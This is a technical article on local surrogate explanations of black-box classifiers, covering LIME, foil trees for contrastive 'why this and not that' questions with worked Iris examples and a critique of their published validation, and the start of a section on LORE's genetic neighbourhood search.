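# Local decision trees as contrastive explanations of black-box models, and the limits of sampling in high dimensions

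## Background: surrogate models, decision trees and questions of the form "why this and not that"

A classifier is a program that assigns a case, usually described by a row of feature values, to one of several classes. A bank's classifier may take an applicant's income and debts and return "grant" or "refuse". People who have to act on the output, or are affected by it, often want to know why the classifier gave it. One way to explain it is to generate many similar cases, record the classifier's output for each, and train a small decision tree on the results. An analyst can then read from the tree which conditions separate the class the classifier gave from the class someone expected.

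### Black boxes and surrogates

Many accurate classifiers are hard to understand by inspecting them directly. A random forest combines the votes of hundreds of trees, and a neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, attribute the opacity of such models largely to their complexity and the non-linear relationships inside them. Treating a classifier as a black box means ignoring its internals and only submitting inputs and observing the outputs.

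The same method then works on any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) call this property being model-agnostic. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, they list it among their requirements for an explanation method, partly because it lets an analyst compare explanations across rival models. But all the evidence about the black box comes from the points where somebody has queried it.

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate the black box. Its training labels are the black box's outputs, not the true classes, so a good surrogate also reproduces the black box's mistakes. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's predictions agree with the black box's on a stated set of points. A global surrogate imitates the black box over the whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only near the instance whose classification somebody wants explained.

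### How a decision tree works

A decision tree is a flow chart of tests, called splits. The top node tests a feature against a value, for example whether income is at most 30 (in thousands). Cases that meet the condition go down one branch and the rest go down the other. Further splits follow until each case reaches a leaf, a node with no test. Each leaf stores the share of each class among the training cases that reached it, and the tree predicts the most common class in the leaf.

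Training means choosing the splits. Suppose a black box has labelled eight loan applicants. The four with the label "grant" all have incomes above 30 and debts of at most 10. Of the four with the label "refuse", one has an income above 30 but debts above 10. The other three have incomes of at most 30, and two of those three have debts of at most 10. A common measure of how mixed a set $S$ of cases is, with $p_c$ the share of class $c$, is its entropy,

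$$H(S) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c ,$$

which is 0 for a pure set and 1 for an even mix of two classes. The gain of a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, each group counting in proportion to its size. The eight applicants start at an entropy of 1. Splitting on income leaves one pure group of three refusals and one group of five with an entropy of 0.72, for a gain of 0.55. Splitting on debts yields a gain of only 0.31, so income becomes the first test. A second split, on debts, then separates the one remaining refusal from the four grants. If the training cases carry unequal weights, sums of weights take the place of counts, and nothing else changes.

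This procedure is greedy because it takes the best split available at each node and never reconsiders it. It can therefore miss a pattern that two splits together would capture. For example, when the class depends on whether two yes/no features differ, neither feature alone may give any gain. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, warn that greedy splitting can produce suboptimal or unstable trees. If two candidate splits at the top have nearly equal gains, a few different training points can reverse their order and change everything below.

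Another weakness of decision trees is that each split divides the training data, so the choices near the bottom rest on few cases. A surrogate can partly avoid this because the model it imitates can label as many new cases as an analyst generates. Craven and Shavlik made this point in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, was an early way to build a global tree surrogate. At each node, it generates cases that satisfy all the splits above, queries a neural network for their classes, and considers a minimum number of cases (1,000 in their experiments) before choosing a split. It first expands the node where the tree could gain the most fidelity, estimated as the share of cases reaching the node times the share of those on which the tree and network disagree.

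On four data sets with between 13 and 64 features, Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes and measured fidelity on held-out test cases. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a set of DNA promoter sequences to 95.9% on congressional voting records. The trees were also more accurate than those that C4.5, a standard tree learner, trained on the original data, though the advantage was not statistically significant on the promoter set. On heart disease, their trees reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for C4.5 and 84.5% for the networks. Although these problems are small by present standards, the least faithful tree disagreed with its network on about one test case in seven. A very large tree explains little, but Craven and Shavlik conceded that in some domains only a very large tree would describe a network with high fidelity.

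### The local recipe

The local approach gives up the whole in order to get one part right with a small model. Ribeiro and colleagues gave it its standard form in LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which has four steps:

1. Sample: generate points around the instance $x$. The procedure that does this is the sampler.
2. Label: query the black box $f$ at each point.
3. Weight: give each point a weight that falls with its distance from $x$.
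4. Fit: train a simple model $g$ on the weighted, labelled points.

The set of labelled points is the neighbourhood. Formally, the explanation of $x$ is

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \,\bigl[\, \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) \,\bigr].$$

Here $G$ is the family of simple models under consideration, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity: the depth of the tree if $g$ is a tree, the number of non-zero weights if $g$ is linear. For the loss Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted sum of squared errors,

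$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $f(z)$ is the probability the black box gives to the class in question, $z'$ is a simplified version of the point $z$ that a person can read (for a text, which words are present), and $D$ is a distance. The function $\pi_x$ is the kernel and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A point at distance $\sigma$ from the instance has a weight of 0.37, a point at twice that distance has 0.018, and a point at three times has about 0.0001. The width therefore decides what "local" means, and a sensible value becomes harder to find as the number of features grows.

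Nobody solves the minimisation exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of features, pick them with one standard regression method and fit the weights with another. Those who use a tree usually cap its depth and train it greedily. Ribeiro and colleagues also expected the weighting to make their method fairly robust to sampling noise, but ten years later Bouyahia and Kalogeratos count among its known problems that small changes in the sample can markedly change the explanations.

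A good global surrogate does not make a local one unnecessary. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but this is true only of a perfect copy. A global tree that agrees with the black box on 94% of test cases may have most of its disagreements in the region around the applicant who wants an explanation.

### A rule against a list of weights

Ribeiro and colleagues named decision trees as one possible choice of $g$ but used linear models, and most of their successors have done the same. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tabulate fifteen methods, including LIME and their own. Ten of these fit some kind of linear model, and three fit some kind of tree.

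The choice of surrogate changes the explanation the user gets. A linear surrogate gives a list of weights. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation shows sneezing and headache counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. The list shows the direction and strength of each feature's influence, but not the value at which the prediction would change. An analyst can calculate where a linear model crosses from one class to the other, but infinitely many combinations of changes reach that boundary, and the weights alone don't single one out.

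Each path from a decision tree's top node to a leaf is a conjunction of conditions, all of which hold for every case in the leaf. In the loan example, one path is "income above 30 and debts of at most 10: grant". State and colleagues define the explanation of a tree's prediction for an instance as the path that the instance follows, and note that most rule-based explanation methods share this definition. Paths to leaves with other predictions show what an input would have to look like to get a different class. For example, an applicant with an income of 25 and debts of 5 meets the debt condition for "grant" and fails only the income condition.

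The decision boundary, the surface in feature space where the black box changes from one class to another, need not run parallel to any axis. This is a problem for ordinary decision trees, which test one feature at a time. State and colleagues use the example of a cup of water that is liquid when the room temperature and the warmth added by a heater sum to between 0 and 100 degrees. Their own trees can test this sum directly, but an ordinary tree can only approximate the slanting boundary with a staircase, and each step adds a split and makes the rule longer.

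### Fact and foil

There is a long-standing argument that people who ask why a model gave a certain class usually want to know why it gave that class rather than another. If so, the tree's other paths are relevant to the explanation. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher of science Peter Lipton starts from the view that to explain an event is to give its causes. Another of his essays, *Making a Difference*, addresses the difficulty that every event has a great many causes and only some of them explain it to a given person. Asked about a famine in India, a peasant may cite the drought, and an official of the World Health Organization may cite the government's failure to stock food. Both are right, because they are answering different questions: why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and why there was one in India rather than in other countries. In each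 question, what happened is the fact and the alternative that did not happen is the foil.

Lipton holds that an answer must cite a cause of the fact, and that this cause must have no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Smith has paresis (a late effect of syphilis) and Jones does not, Smith's untreated syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser test, which requires only that the cited cause of the fact would not have been a cause of the foil. Lipton objects that if both men had had syphilis, Smith's infection would still pass this test, since it could never have caused paresis in Jones, but it would not explain why only Smith developed paresis.

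Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, applied the idea to classifiers, using the example of a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. The beetle's six legs fully answer the question "Why a beetle rather than a spider?", but flies also have six legs, so the answer to "Why a beetle rather than a fly?" must cite another difference, such as the number of eyes. Neither answer requires the full definition of a beetle. Foils are therefore useful for explaining a model with hundreds of features, because the explanation can leave out everything that fact and foil have in common.

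Lipton admits that his account works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. A question about one applicant and two incompatible classes involves only one actual case. Lipton also remarks that we would ideally compare a case with itself in a nearby possible world, and that Jones stands in for the Smith who stayed healthy. With a black box, no stand-in is needed, because an analyst can change the applicant's income, keep the other features fixed and query the model again, as often as the budget allows. Sampling around an instance is this experiment on a large scale.

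Miller reports that most authors in the field consider every why-question contrastive, though the foil is often unspoken. He cites an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which people asked to explain why a robot belonged to a category concentrated on the features that distinguished it from the alternative, while people asked only to describe the robots mentioned more features overall. He also notes that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, holding that some questions, typically those asked out of curiosity, have no foil and call for an unbroken causal story. Their objection seems reasonable, but it doesn't rule out local trees, because the method requires only that many questions have a foil and that the explainer knows what it is.

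The latter condition is harder to meet. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) gave 200 people fifteen short scenarios. One group chose which contrast a questioner had in mind. Other groups judged what was likely to happen next, which alternative was closest to what did happen, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened correlated most strongly with the choice of foil (0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation). The scenarios concerned everyday actions such as opening a window, and offered three options each, so the figures do not transfer directly to loan decisions. They do cast some doubt on the default foil in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018), which uses a local tree to separate the foil from all other classes. That default is the black box's second most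 likely class, which reflects the model's probabilities and may not be the alternative the user had in mind.

### What a contrastive rule is about

A contrastive rule is a set of conditions on features under which the surrogate predicts a class other than the fact. Some papers call it a counterfactual rule, and call a changed version of the instance that satisfies the rule a counterfactual instance. These terms can be confused with causal counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if some cause had been absent. To avoid this confusion, Miller uses "counterfactual" only for the absent cause and "foil" for the absent outcome, while State and colleagues don't use the word "counterfactual" at all.

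In the loan example, the rule "income above 30 and debts of at most 10" describes which rows of numbers get the output "grant". It does not imply that an applicant who takes a second job will get the loan, because the second job may change other features that the bank records. It also does not imply that a higher income would make the applicant repay. A classifier may use a feature that merely accompanies the outcome, and a faithful rule should then include that feature, because the user asked about the classifier. The rule directly describes the surrogate, and it describes the black box only to the extent that the surrogate is faithful to it in the region between the instance and the foil.

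## The foil tree: how it is trained and read

Any local tree with a leaf for the foil can provide a contrastive rule, but van der Waa and colleagues designed a tree solely for this purpose, with only two outputs, "foil" and "not foil". They proposed it as a remedy for explanations that list every feature with its importance, since such lists grow with the number of features and any cut-off is arbitrary. They also considered ranking the features separately for the fact and the foil and comparing the two rankings, but rejected this because a feature can have the same rank in both and still play an entirely different role in each. A tree avoids this problem because each condition gives a threshold and specifies whether the feature must be above or below it.

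### The eight steps

The method runs as follows:

1. Retrieve the fact, the class that the black box gives the instance.
2. Identify the foil. Either the user names it, or the program takes the black box's second most likely class.
3. Obtain a neighbourhood. The points can come from an existing data set, from a normal distribution, from the separate distribution of each feature, or from a more complex sampler. The black box labels them all.
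4. Train a decision tree to tell the foil from every other class, giving more weight to points close to the instance.
5. Run the instance down the tree to find the fact-leaf.
6. Choose a foil-leaf, by default the leaf predicting the foil that has the fewest decision nodes between it and the fact-leaf.
7. Compare the paths to the two leaves, remove what they share, and merge any remaining conditions on the same feature.
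8. Present the difference to the user, for instance by filling in a sentence template.

Step 4 is one-versus-all training. If there are five classes, the fact and the three other non-foil classes all get the label "not foil", so the tree does not have to learn the boundaries between those four. Despite its name, the fact-leaf therefore shows only that the tree places the instance outside the foil class, not which of the other classes it belongs to.

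Van der Waa and colleagues do not prescribe a sampler or a weighting formula for steps 3 and 4. They say only that nearby points should count for more, as in LIME. Two programs can therefore follow all eight steps and still train on very different neighbourhoods, so a good result with one sampler does not carry over to another.

### An Iris flower worked by hand

The Iris data set contains 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species, Setosa, Versicolor and Virginica. It records the length and width of each flower's sepals and petals in centimetres. Suppose a black box classifies all 150 flowers correctly, and these flowers form the neighbourhood, weighted equally for now. The instance is a Setosa flower with a petal width of 0.2 cm, and the user asks why it is Setosa and not Versicolor.

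The tree has to separate 50 foil points from 100 others, which gives a starting entropy of 0.92. Splitting petal width at 0.8 sends all the Setosa flowers one way and leaves an even mix of Versicolor and Virginica on the other side, for a gain of 0.25. Splitting at 1.75 first would gain only 0.18, so the greedy learner starts with 0.8. (Splitting petal length at 2.45 would gain exactly as much, so the software's way of breaking ties decides which feature the user hears about.) The next split, at 1.75, divides the remaining 100 flowers, and the tree now has three leaves:

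| Petal width | Flowers in the leaf | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| at most 0.8 | 50 Setosa | not Versicolor |
| above 0.8 and at most 1.75 | 49 Versicolor, 5 Virginica | Versicolor |
| above 1.75 | 1 Versicolor, 45 Virginica | not Versicolor |

The instance falls into the top leaf, and only one leaf predicts the foil, so the flower would be Versicolor if its petal width were above 0.8 cm and at most 1.75 cm. The upper limit comes from including Virginica flowers in the training data. A tree trained only on Setosa and Versicolor would have given only the lower limit, and a user could have wrongly concluded that a flower with a petal width of 2.3 cm would be Versicolor rather than Virginica.

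Proximity weights can remove the upper limit again. Suppose each Setosa flower has a weight of 1, each Versicolor flower 0.2, and each Virginica flower, which lies further away, 0.01. By weight, the neighbourhood is then 83% "not Versicolor", so a learner that stops splitting at 90% purity still makes the first split at 0.8. But the branch above 0.8 is 95% Versicolor, so the learner never makes the split at 1.75, and its rule becomes "above 0.8". A narrow kernel thus makes the tree more faithful close to the instance but less faithful further away, where the foil may lie.

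Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the method is also asymmetrical. If the user has a Versicolor flower and asks why it is not Setosa, the program trains a new tree to recognise Setosa. This tree needs only one split, and the answer is "petal width at most 0.8". The opposite question needed both a lower and an upper bound. Even if the two trees were the same, the program would subtract the paths in the opposite order.

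### The split where the two paths part

In step 7, as van der Waa and colleagues word it, the program removes every parent node that the two leaves share. In the Iris tree, the node that tests petal width against 0.8 is a parent of both leaves. Removing it leaves only "at most 1.75", which a flower with a petal width of 0.2 already meets, so the explanation would cite no difference. If both leaves were direct children of the same node, no conditions would be left.

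The difficulty disappears if the program subtracts conditions instead of nodes. Two paths can pass through the same node and leave it on different branches, in which case they share the test but not its outcome. With $w$ for petal width, the paths are

$$P_{\text{fact}} = \{w \le 0.8\}, \qquad P_{\text{foil}} = \{w > 0.8,\; w \le 1.75\},$$

and $P_{\text{foil}} \setminus P_{\text{fact}}$ keeps both foil conditions, which merge into the interval found above.

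The conclusion of the 2018 paper supports this reading: van der Waa and colleagues start from the lowest common ancestor, the last node that the two paths share, and keep what holds for the foil-leaf but not for the fact-leaf. The published code appears to do the same. *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)* (Robeer, 2018), the documentation of the accompanying Python package, shows the output for a Setosa flower that a random forest classified: Setosa instead of Versicolor because sepal length is at most 6.517 and petal width at most 0.868. The condition on petal width is the kind of split that separates Setosa from the other species, but a single output doesn't show what the code does with every tree.

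*Privacy-Preserving Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (Veugen, Kamphorst and Marcus, 2022) offers another solution, in a version of the method adapted to black boxes that must stay secret. It follows the path from the lowest common ancestor down to the foil-leaf and discards every condition that the instance already meets. The condition at the ancestor always remains, because the instance took the other branch there. But the Setosa flower already meets "at most 1.75", so the upper limit is discarded and the rule is again "above 0.8".

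Subtracting conditions has a similar weakness when the two paths share a condition that matters. Suppose the instance is a Virginica flower and the foil is again Versicolor. Both paths contain "above 0.8", so subtraction removes it and leaves "petal width at most 1.75". A petal width of 0.3 satisfies this rule, but a flower with that width is a Setosa. Using a contrastive rule therefore means assuming that whatever it leaves out stays the same, and this assumption fails when a shared condition is on the feature that has to change. A simple fix would be to keep every condition on the path to the foil-leaf that concerns a feature that has to change. In both Iris cases this restores the full interval, and the answer still mentions only one feature because conditions on the same feature merge.

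### The published Iris dialogue

Van der Waa and colleagues illustrate their method with a short dialogue in which the system has classified a flower as Setosa and the user asks why it is not Versicolor. According to the system's answer, a Versicolor would need a petal width of at most 0.8 and a sepal width above 3.3.

The rule printed for the foil, Versicolor, actually describes the fact, Setosa. No Versicolor flower in the Iris set has a petal width below 1.0, while all 50 Setosa flowers have petal widths of at most 0.6. Only one Versicolor has a sepal width above 3.3, compared with more than half of the Setosa flowers.

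Perhaps somebody swapped the two class names, since the dialogue would make sense if the flower were Versicolor and the foil Setosa. Or the template may have printed the conditions on the instance's side of each split as if they were conditions for the foil. Robeer's package does print the instance's side, but correctly presents it as the reason the flower is Setosa. Robeer then adds that the forest would have predicted Versicolor if both measurements had been above their thresholds.

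That interpretation gets the direction of the change right but doesn't describe Versicolor flowers in general. Fewer than one in five of them have sepals longer than 6.517 cm, and because the rule sets no upper limit on petal width, it covers more Virginica flowers (22 of 50) than Versicolor ones (8 of 50). Anyone can test such a claim by changing the instance to satisfy the rule and querying the black box once more. In the dialogue, the original Setosa flower would already have met the condition on petal width, which should have raised suspicion even without a query.

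### Choosing among several foil-leaves

The Iris tree had only one foil-leaf, but larger trees often have several, and each yields a different answer. Van der Waa and colleagues describe the choice as a search through a graph. The nodes and leaves of the tree are the points of the graph, each branch is an edge with a weight, and the program looks for the foil-leaf $\ell$ with the cheapest path from the fact-leaf:

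$$\ell^{*} = \arg\min_{\ell \,\in\, \text{foil-leaves}} \;\; \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{path}(\text{fact-leaf},\, \ell)} w(e).$$

In the paper's experiments every edge has a weight of 1, so the search returns the nearest foil-leaf, which gives a short explanation. The paper acknowledges that this leaf may cover only a few points or classify them badly. It suggests giving lower weights to edges that lead to more accurate parts of the tree, but leaves this for future work and offers no formula.

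For example, suppose the weight of an edge is the error rate of the node it leads to. The fact-leaf's sibling predicts the foil but misclassifies 40% of its points, and the parent node has an error rate of 10%, so the path to the sibling has a total weight of 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50. Another foil-leaf is four edges away, through nodes with error rates of 10%, 5% and 3%, and misclassifies only 2% of its points. The path to it has a total weight of 0.20, so the method would choose this leaf, although the explanation may be longer.

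Robeer's package offers four strategies for choosing a foil-leaf: the closest leaf, the leaf with the most foil samples, the most informative leaf by impurity, and a random leaf. None of them accounts for how far the instance would have to move in the feature space. The closest leaf is the one separated by the fewest nodes in the tree, so it may require an applicant to triple their income even when a more distant leaf requires only a slightly higher income and slightly lower debts. LORE, another method that reads contrastive rules from a local tree, counts the conditions that the instance does not yet meet. This is closer to what the user cares about, but it still ignores the size of each change.

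### The 2018 validation

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the foil tree on three public data sets from the UCI repository: Iris, the Pima Indians diabetes data and the Cleveland heart disease data. On each they trained a random forest, a logistic regression (a linear classifier), a support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network, always using the second most likely class as the foil. Mean length is the average number of conditions in an explanation. "Accuracy" and "fidelity" here are both F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Accuracy compares the tree's predictions with the true labels, and fidelity compares them with the black box's outputs, both on test data.

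| Data set (features, as the paper counts them) | Black box | F1 of black box | Mean length | Accuracy of tree | Fidelity of tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | Random forest | 0.93 | 1.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.93 | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| | SVM | 0.93 | 1.37 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | Neural network | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Diabetes (9) | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
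| | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| | SVM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| | Neural network | 1.00 | 1.66 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Heart disease (13) | Random forest | 0.94 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | SVM | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| | Neural network | 1.00 | 1.56 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Explanations had 1.33 conditions on average. Mean fidelity was 0.93, with a range of 0.86 to 0.99, and mean accuracy was 0.92. A single explanation took between 5 and 106 milliseconds. The explanations were short partly because the program always picked the nearest foil-leaf.

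An explanation with no conditions leaves the question unanswered. If a share $q$ of the questions gets no conditions and every other question gets at least one, the mean length is at least $1 - q$, so a mean of 0.98 implies that at least about 2% of the questions went unanswered. Van der Waa and colleagues confirm that the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil for three of the four diabetes black boxes, but they don't give the reason. One possible cause is a neighbourhood with so few foil points that no leaf predicts the foil. Another is a tree that misclassifies the instance and puts it in a foil-leaf, which leaves no path to compare.

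The black boxes' scores are harder to explain. All four reach an F1 of 1.00 on the diabetes data, where classifiers usually get only about three quarters of the cases right. Three of the four also reach 1.00 on heart disease, where Craven and Shavlik's networks had an accuracy of 84.5%. Van der Waa and colleagues count nine features and 769 cases in the diabetes data, whereas the usual version has eight features and 768 cases. Both counts are one too high, which would happen if they included the outcome column and the header row.

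If the outcome leaked into the inputs, that would explain why even a linear classifier got everything right and why three different black boxes have identical rows. But a foil tree should then also have found the leaked column with one split and scored close to 1.00, not 0.94. The heart disease data also have the correct 13 features, so the feature count doesn't suggest leakage there. The black boxes' F1 scores may instead come from their training data, which could explain a random forest's perfect score but hardly a logistic regression's. Robeer's documentation doesn't settle the matter, because its worked example uses only Iris.

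The perfect scores also make the table less informative than it looks. If a black box predicts every true label, a tree's fidelity to it must equal the tree's accuracy, as it does in all seven rows with an F1 of 1.00. In the other five rows, the mean fidelity is still 0.92 and the mean accuracy 0.90, but four of those rows are for Iris, which has four features and where two splits are enough to classify most instances. The test set also covers the whole range of the data, so none of these scores measures agreement close to the instance being explained.

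Robeer's (2018) master's thesis behind the method, *Contrastive Explanation for Machine Learning*, reports similar figures, with a fidelity of 94%, an accuracy of 88% and a mean explanation length of 1.19. The contrastive explanations were on average 78% shorter than the non-contrastive ones, which had a mean length of 5.37.

### Do people benefit from contrastive rules?

Robeer also showed contrastive and non-contrastive explanations to 121 people. They found the contrastive ones more understandable, more informative and closer to their own decision-making, and were more willing to act on the decision. But preferring an explanation or being willing to act on the decision does not show that someone has understood the system. The rule in the Iris dialogue is wrong even though it is short and clear.

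Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested understanding more directly. In two experiments, they asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine having it, with a separate group of 45 for each experiment. A fictitious system advised participants to take more or less insulin than usual. Some got a contrastive rule with the advice, such as a temperature above which the system would have recommended a different dose. Others got two similar past situations, one for each kind of advice, and a control group got no explanation.

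In the first experiment, participants saw 18 situations with advice and then had to predict the advice in 30 new ones and pick the decisive factor out of three. Rules helped people identify the factor, even though the control group managed this in nearly 70% of cases, where guessing would give 33%. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved the predictions. People who had seen rules believed that they understood the system better than the control group did, but these beliefs did not correlate with their performance.

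In the second experiment the advice was wrong a third of the time, and participants learned this from feedback during the practice phase. Explanations, given as rules or examples, still made participants follow the advice more often than the control group did. The explanations did not significantly improve decisions, though with about fifteen people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

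The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the study tests the format of a contrastive rule and not the foil tree. The test was favourable in one respect, because every rule correctly described the system, which a rule from a surrogate may not do. One would also expect rules in this format not to improve predictions, since each describes one contrast at one instance. Several participants said they found it hard to apply what they had learned to new situations. This may matter little to someone who wants to know about their own case, but it would matter to anyone hoping to learn from a few such rules how the system behaves in general.

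### Private models and other uses

Veugen and colleagues train the foil tree when the explanation provider can query a model but cannot read the labels it returns. This can happen when several organisations use cryptography to train a joint model on sensitive data, such as medical records, without any of them seeing the model or the others' data. The method trains the tree on the hidden labels using secure multi-party computation, in which each party holds a share of every secret number that is meaningless on its own, and the parties calculate with the shares. The user sees only the conditions needed for the explanation and one synthetic point from the foil-leaf as an example.

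The neighbourhood has to be synthetic, because real records would reveal the training data. Veugen and colleagues draw each feature from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the training data, truncated to an interval around the instance. When the interval was too narrow, the classes became unbalanced and the foil could disappear from the tree, which breaks the algorithm. Widening it too much meant the points were no longer local, and the tree became less accurate. This trade-off applies to any foil tree, largely regardless of the black box's privacy, because the points must be close to the instance and still include enough of the foil.

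They tested the procedure on Iris with a small neural network as the black box. Fifty synthetic points seemed to be enough, and the whole computation took less than half a minute. However, they measured the tree's agreement with the network on the same synthetic points used to train the tree, which tends to overstate agreement, and Iris has only four features. Their results show that the cryptography is practical at this scale, but not that fifty points would be enough for other problems.

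Zirkzee (2021), in *Generating Private Contrastive Explanations with Differentially Private Classifiers and Foil Trees*, had taken a different approach to privacy, combining foil trees with classifiers trained to limit what an outsider can learn about any single record. More recently, Berning, Dunning and colleagues (2026), a group that again includes Veugen, use a simpler kind of explanation in *Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations for Federated AI*. Their algorithm searches the combined data of several parties for the point closest to the user's case among those with a different label, and it can handle thousands of points. The user gets an actual case instead of a rule, and has to work out which differences matter.

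TribalGram, a tool for social scientists, also uses contrastive explanation (Ahn, Yan and colleagues, 2021, *Tribe or Not?*). It shows how groups such as conservatives and liberals use language differently on social media. In preliminary interviews, analysts had complained that existing tools gave no reasons for decisions about individuals, so one component of TribalGram explains why a model assigned a person to one group rather than the other. Ahn and colleagues evaluated the tool by interviewing experts from three fields. These interviews are evidence that the tool is useful to analysts, but not that its explanations are faithful to the model.

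Robeer, who wrote the original foil-tree package, no longer maintains it, according to a copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The documentation refers users to a new implementation in explabox, another Python package.

### A shorter answer, but no fewer dimensions

Asking for a contrast can keep the answer short even when there are many features. If an applicant's record has 500 features and two of them separate "refuse" from "grant" in the relevant region, a good foil tree mentions only those two. But to find them, the method still has to solve a problem with more than two dimensions.

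The sampler has to vary all 500 features because the program generates the neighbourhood in step 3 and can identify the relevant features only after it has trained the tree. The contrast removes features from the answer only after the sampling is finished.

A large number of irrelevant features can also put the wrong ones into the answer. Take a node with ten training points, five of them foil and five not, and a yes/no feature that has nothing to do with the class and takes each value with probability one half. The chance that it happens to separate the ten points perfectly is

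$$2 \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{512}.$$

With four such features, the chance that at least one does so is below 1%. With 1,000 it is $1 - (511/512)^{1000}$, or about 86%. The greedy learner could well choose this perfect split, giving the user a rule with a single condition on a feature that the black box does not use. More points at the node make such accidents much rarer, and the black box can label as many as the budget allows. But the number of points that reach the node with meaningful weight depends on the sampler and the kernel, and the contrast does not increase it.

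One-versus-all training makes the tree somewhat easier to fit, since it has to find only the boundary around the foil. But the neighbourhood must then contain enough points of the foil class. If the foil is rare or far from the instance, most of the labelled points will belong to other classes, and the tree will have few examples of the foil to learn from.

An analyst can reduce the number of dimensions by deciding in advance that some features must stay fixed, for example because the applicant cannot change them. This reduction comes from outside knowledge and would be just as large for an explanation without a foil. However, the tree can no longer show that one of the fixed features made the difference.

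The largest data set in the 2018 validation had 13 features, so the results are no evidence about problems with hundreds of features. A low mean explanation length would not be evidence either, because a tree with features selected by chance could produce explanations just as short.

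## LORE: factual and contrastive rules from a generated neighbourhood

A foil tree needs enough foil points in its neighbourhood, but van der Waa and colleagues leave it to the user to find a sampler that supplies them. LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) includes the search for such points. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) run one search for points that the black box puts in the same class as the instance and another for points that it puts in a different class. They then train a decision tree on the combined sets and read from it a factual rule, which states the conditions under which the tree predicts the fact, and one or more contrastive rules. The 2018 version handles tabular data and black boxes with two classes, so the foil is always the other class.

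### Two searches for neighbours

Each search is a genetic algorithm, which alters and recombines candidates at random, keeps those with the best scores and repeats. Here a candidate is a row of feature values and its score is its fitness. For an instance $x$, a black box $b$ and a distance $d$ between 0 and 1, the two fitness functions are

$$\text{fitness}_{=}(z) = [\,b(z) = b(x)\,] + \bigl(1 - d(x,z)\bigr) - [\,z = x\,],$$

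$$\text{fitness}_{\neq}(z) = [\,b(z) \neq b(x)\,] + \bigl(1 - d(x,z)\bigr) - [\,z = x\,].$$

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The last term prevents copies of the instance from getting the highest score. In the search for granted loans near a refused applicant, a granted applicant at distance 0.3 scores 1.7, while a refused one at distance 0.01 scores 0.99. Points with the right class always score higher than points with the wrong class, and among those with the right class, the closest score highest.

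Both searches start from a population made up entirely of copies of the instance and run for ten generations. In each generation, the program does the following:

1. Selection: keep the rows with the highest fitness.
2. Crossover: let some pairs of rows swap their values for two randomly chosen features. A 22-year-old clerk with an income of 1,200 and a 30-year-old with another job and an income of 800 might swap job and income. The new rows are a 22-year-old with another job and an income of 800, and a 30-year-old clerk with an income of 1,200.
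3. Mutation: give some rows new random values. In the paper's illustration, a row with an age of 25 and a loan amount of 10,000 becomes one with an age of 27 and an amount of 7,000, while job and car ownership stay the same.
4. Evaluation: query the black box for every row and calculate the fitness.

The default probabilities are 0.5 for crossover and 0.2 for mutation. Crossover has no effect at first because all the rows are identical, so the initial variety comes from mutation alone. Mutation draws new values from each feature's distribution in the test data, independently of the other features, so it can produce combinations that no real applicant has.

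The distance has to handle categories as well as numbers. With $m$ features, of which $h$ are categorical, Guidotti and colleagues use

$$d(x,z) = \frac{h}{m}\,\text{SM}(x,z) + \frac{m-h}{m}\,\text{NE}(x,z),$$

where SM is the share of categorical features on which the two rows differ and NE is a Euclidean distance on the continuous features, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. If the features are age, income and job, a change of job adds one third to the distance, whatever the new job is. Age and income together can add at most two thirds.

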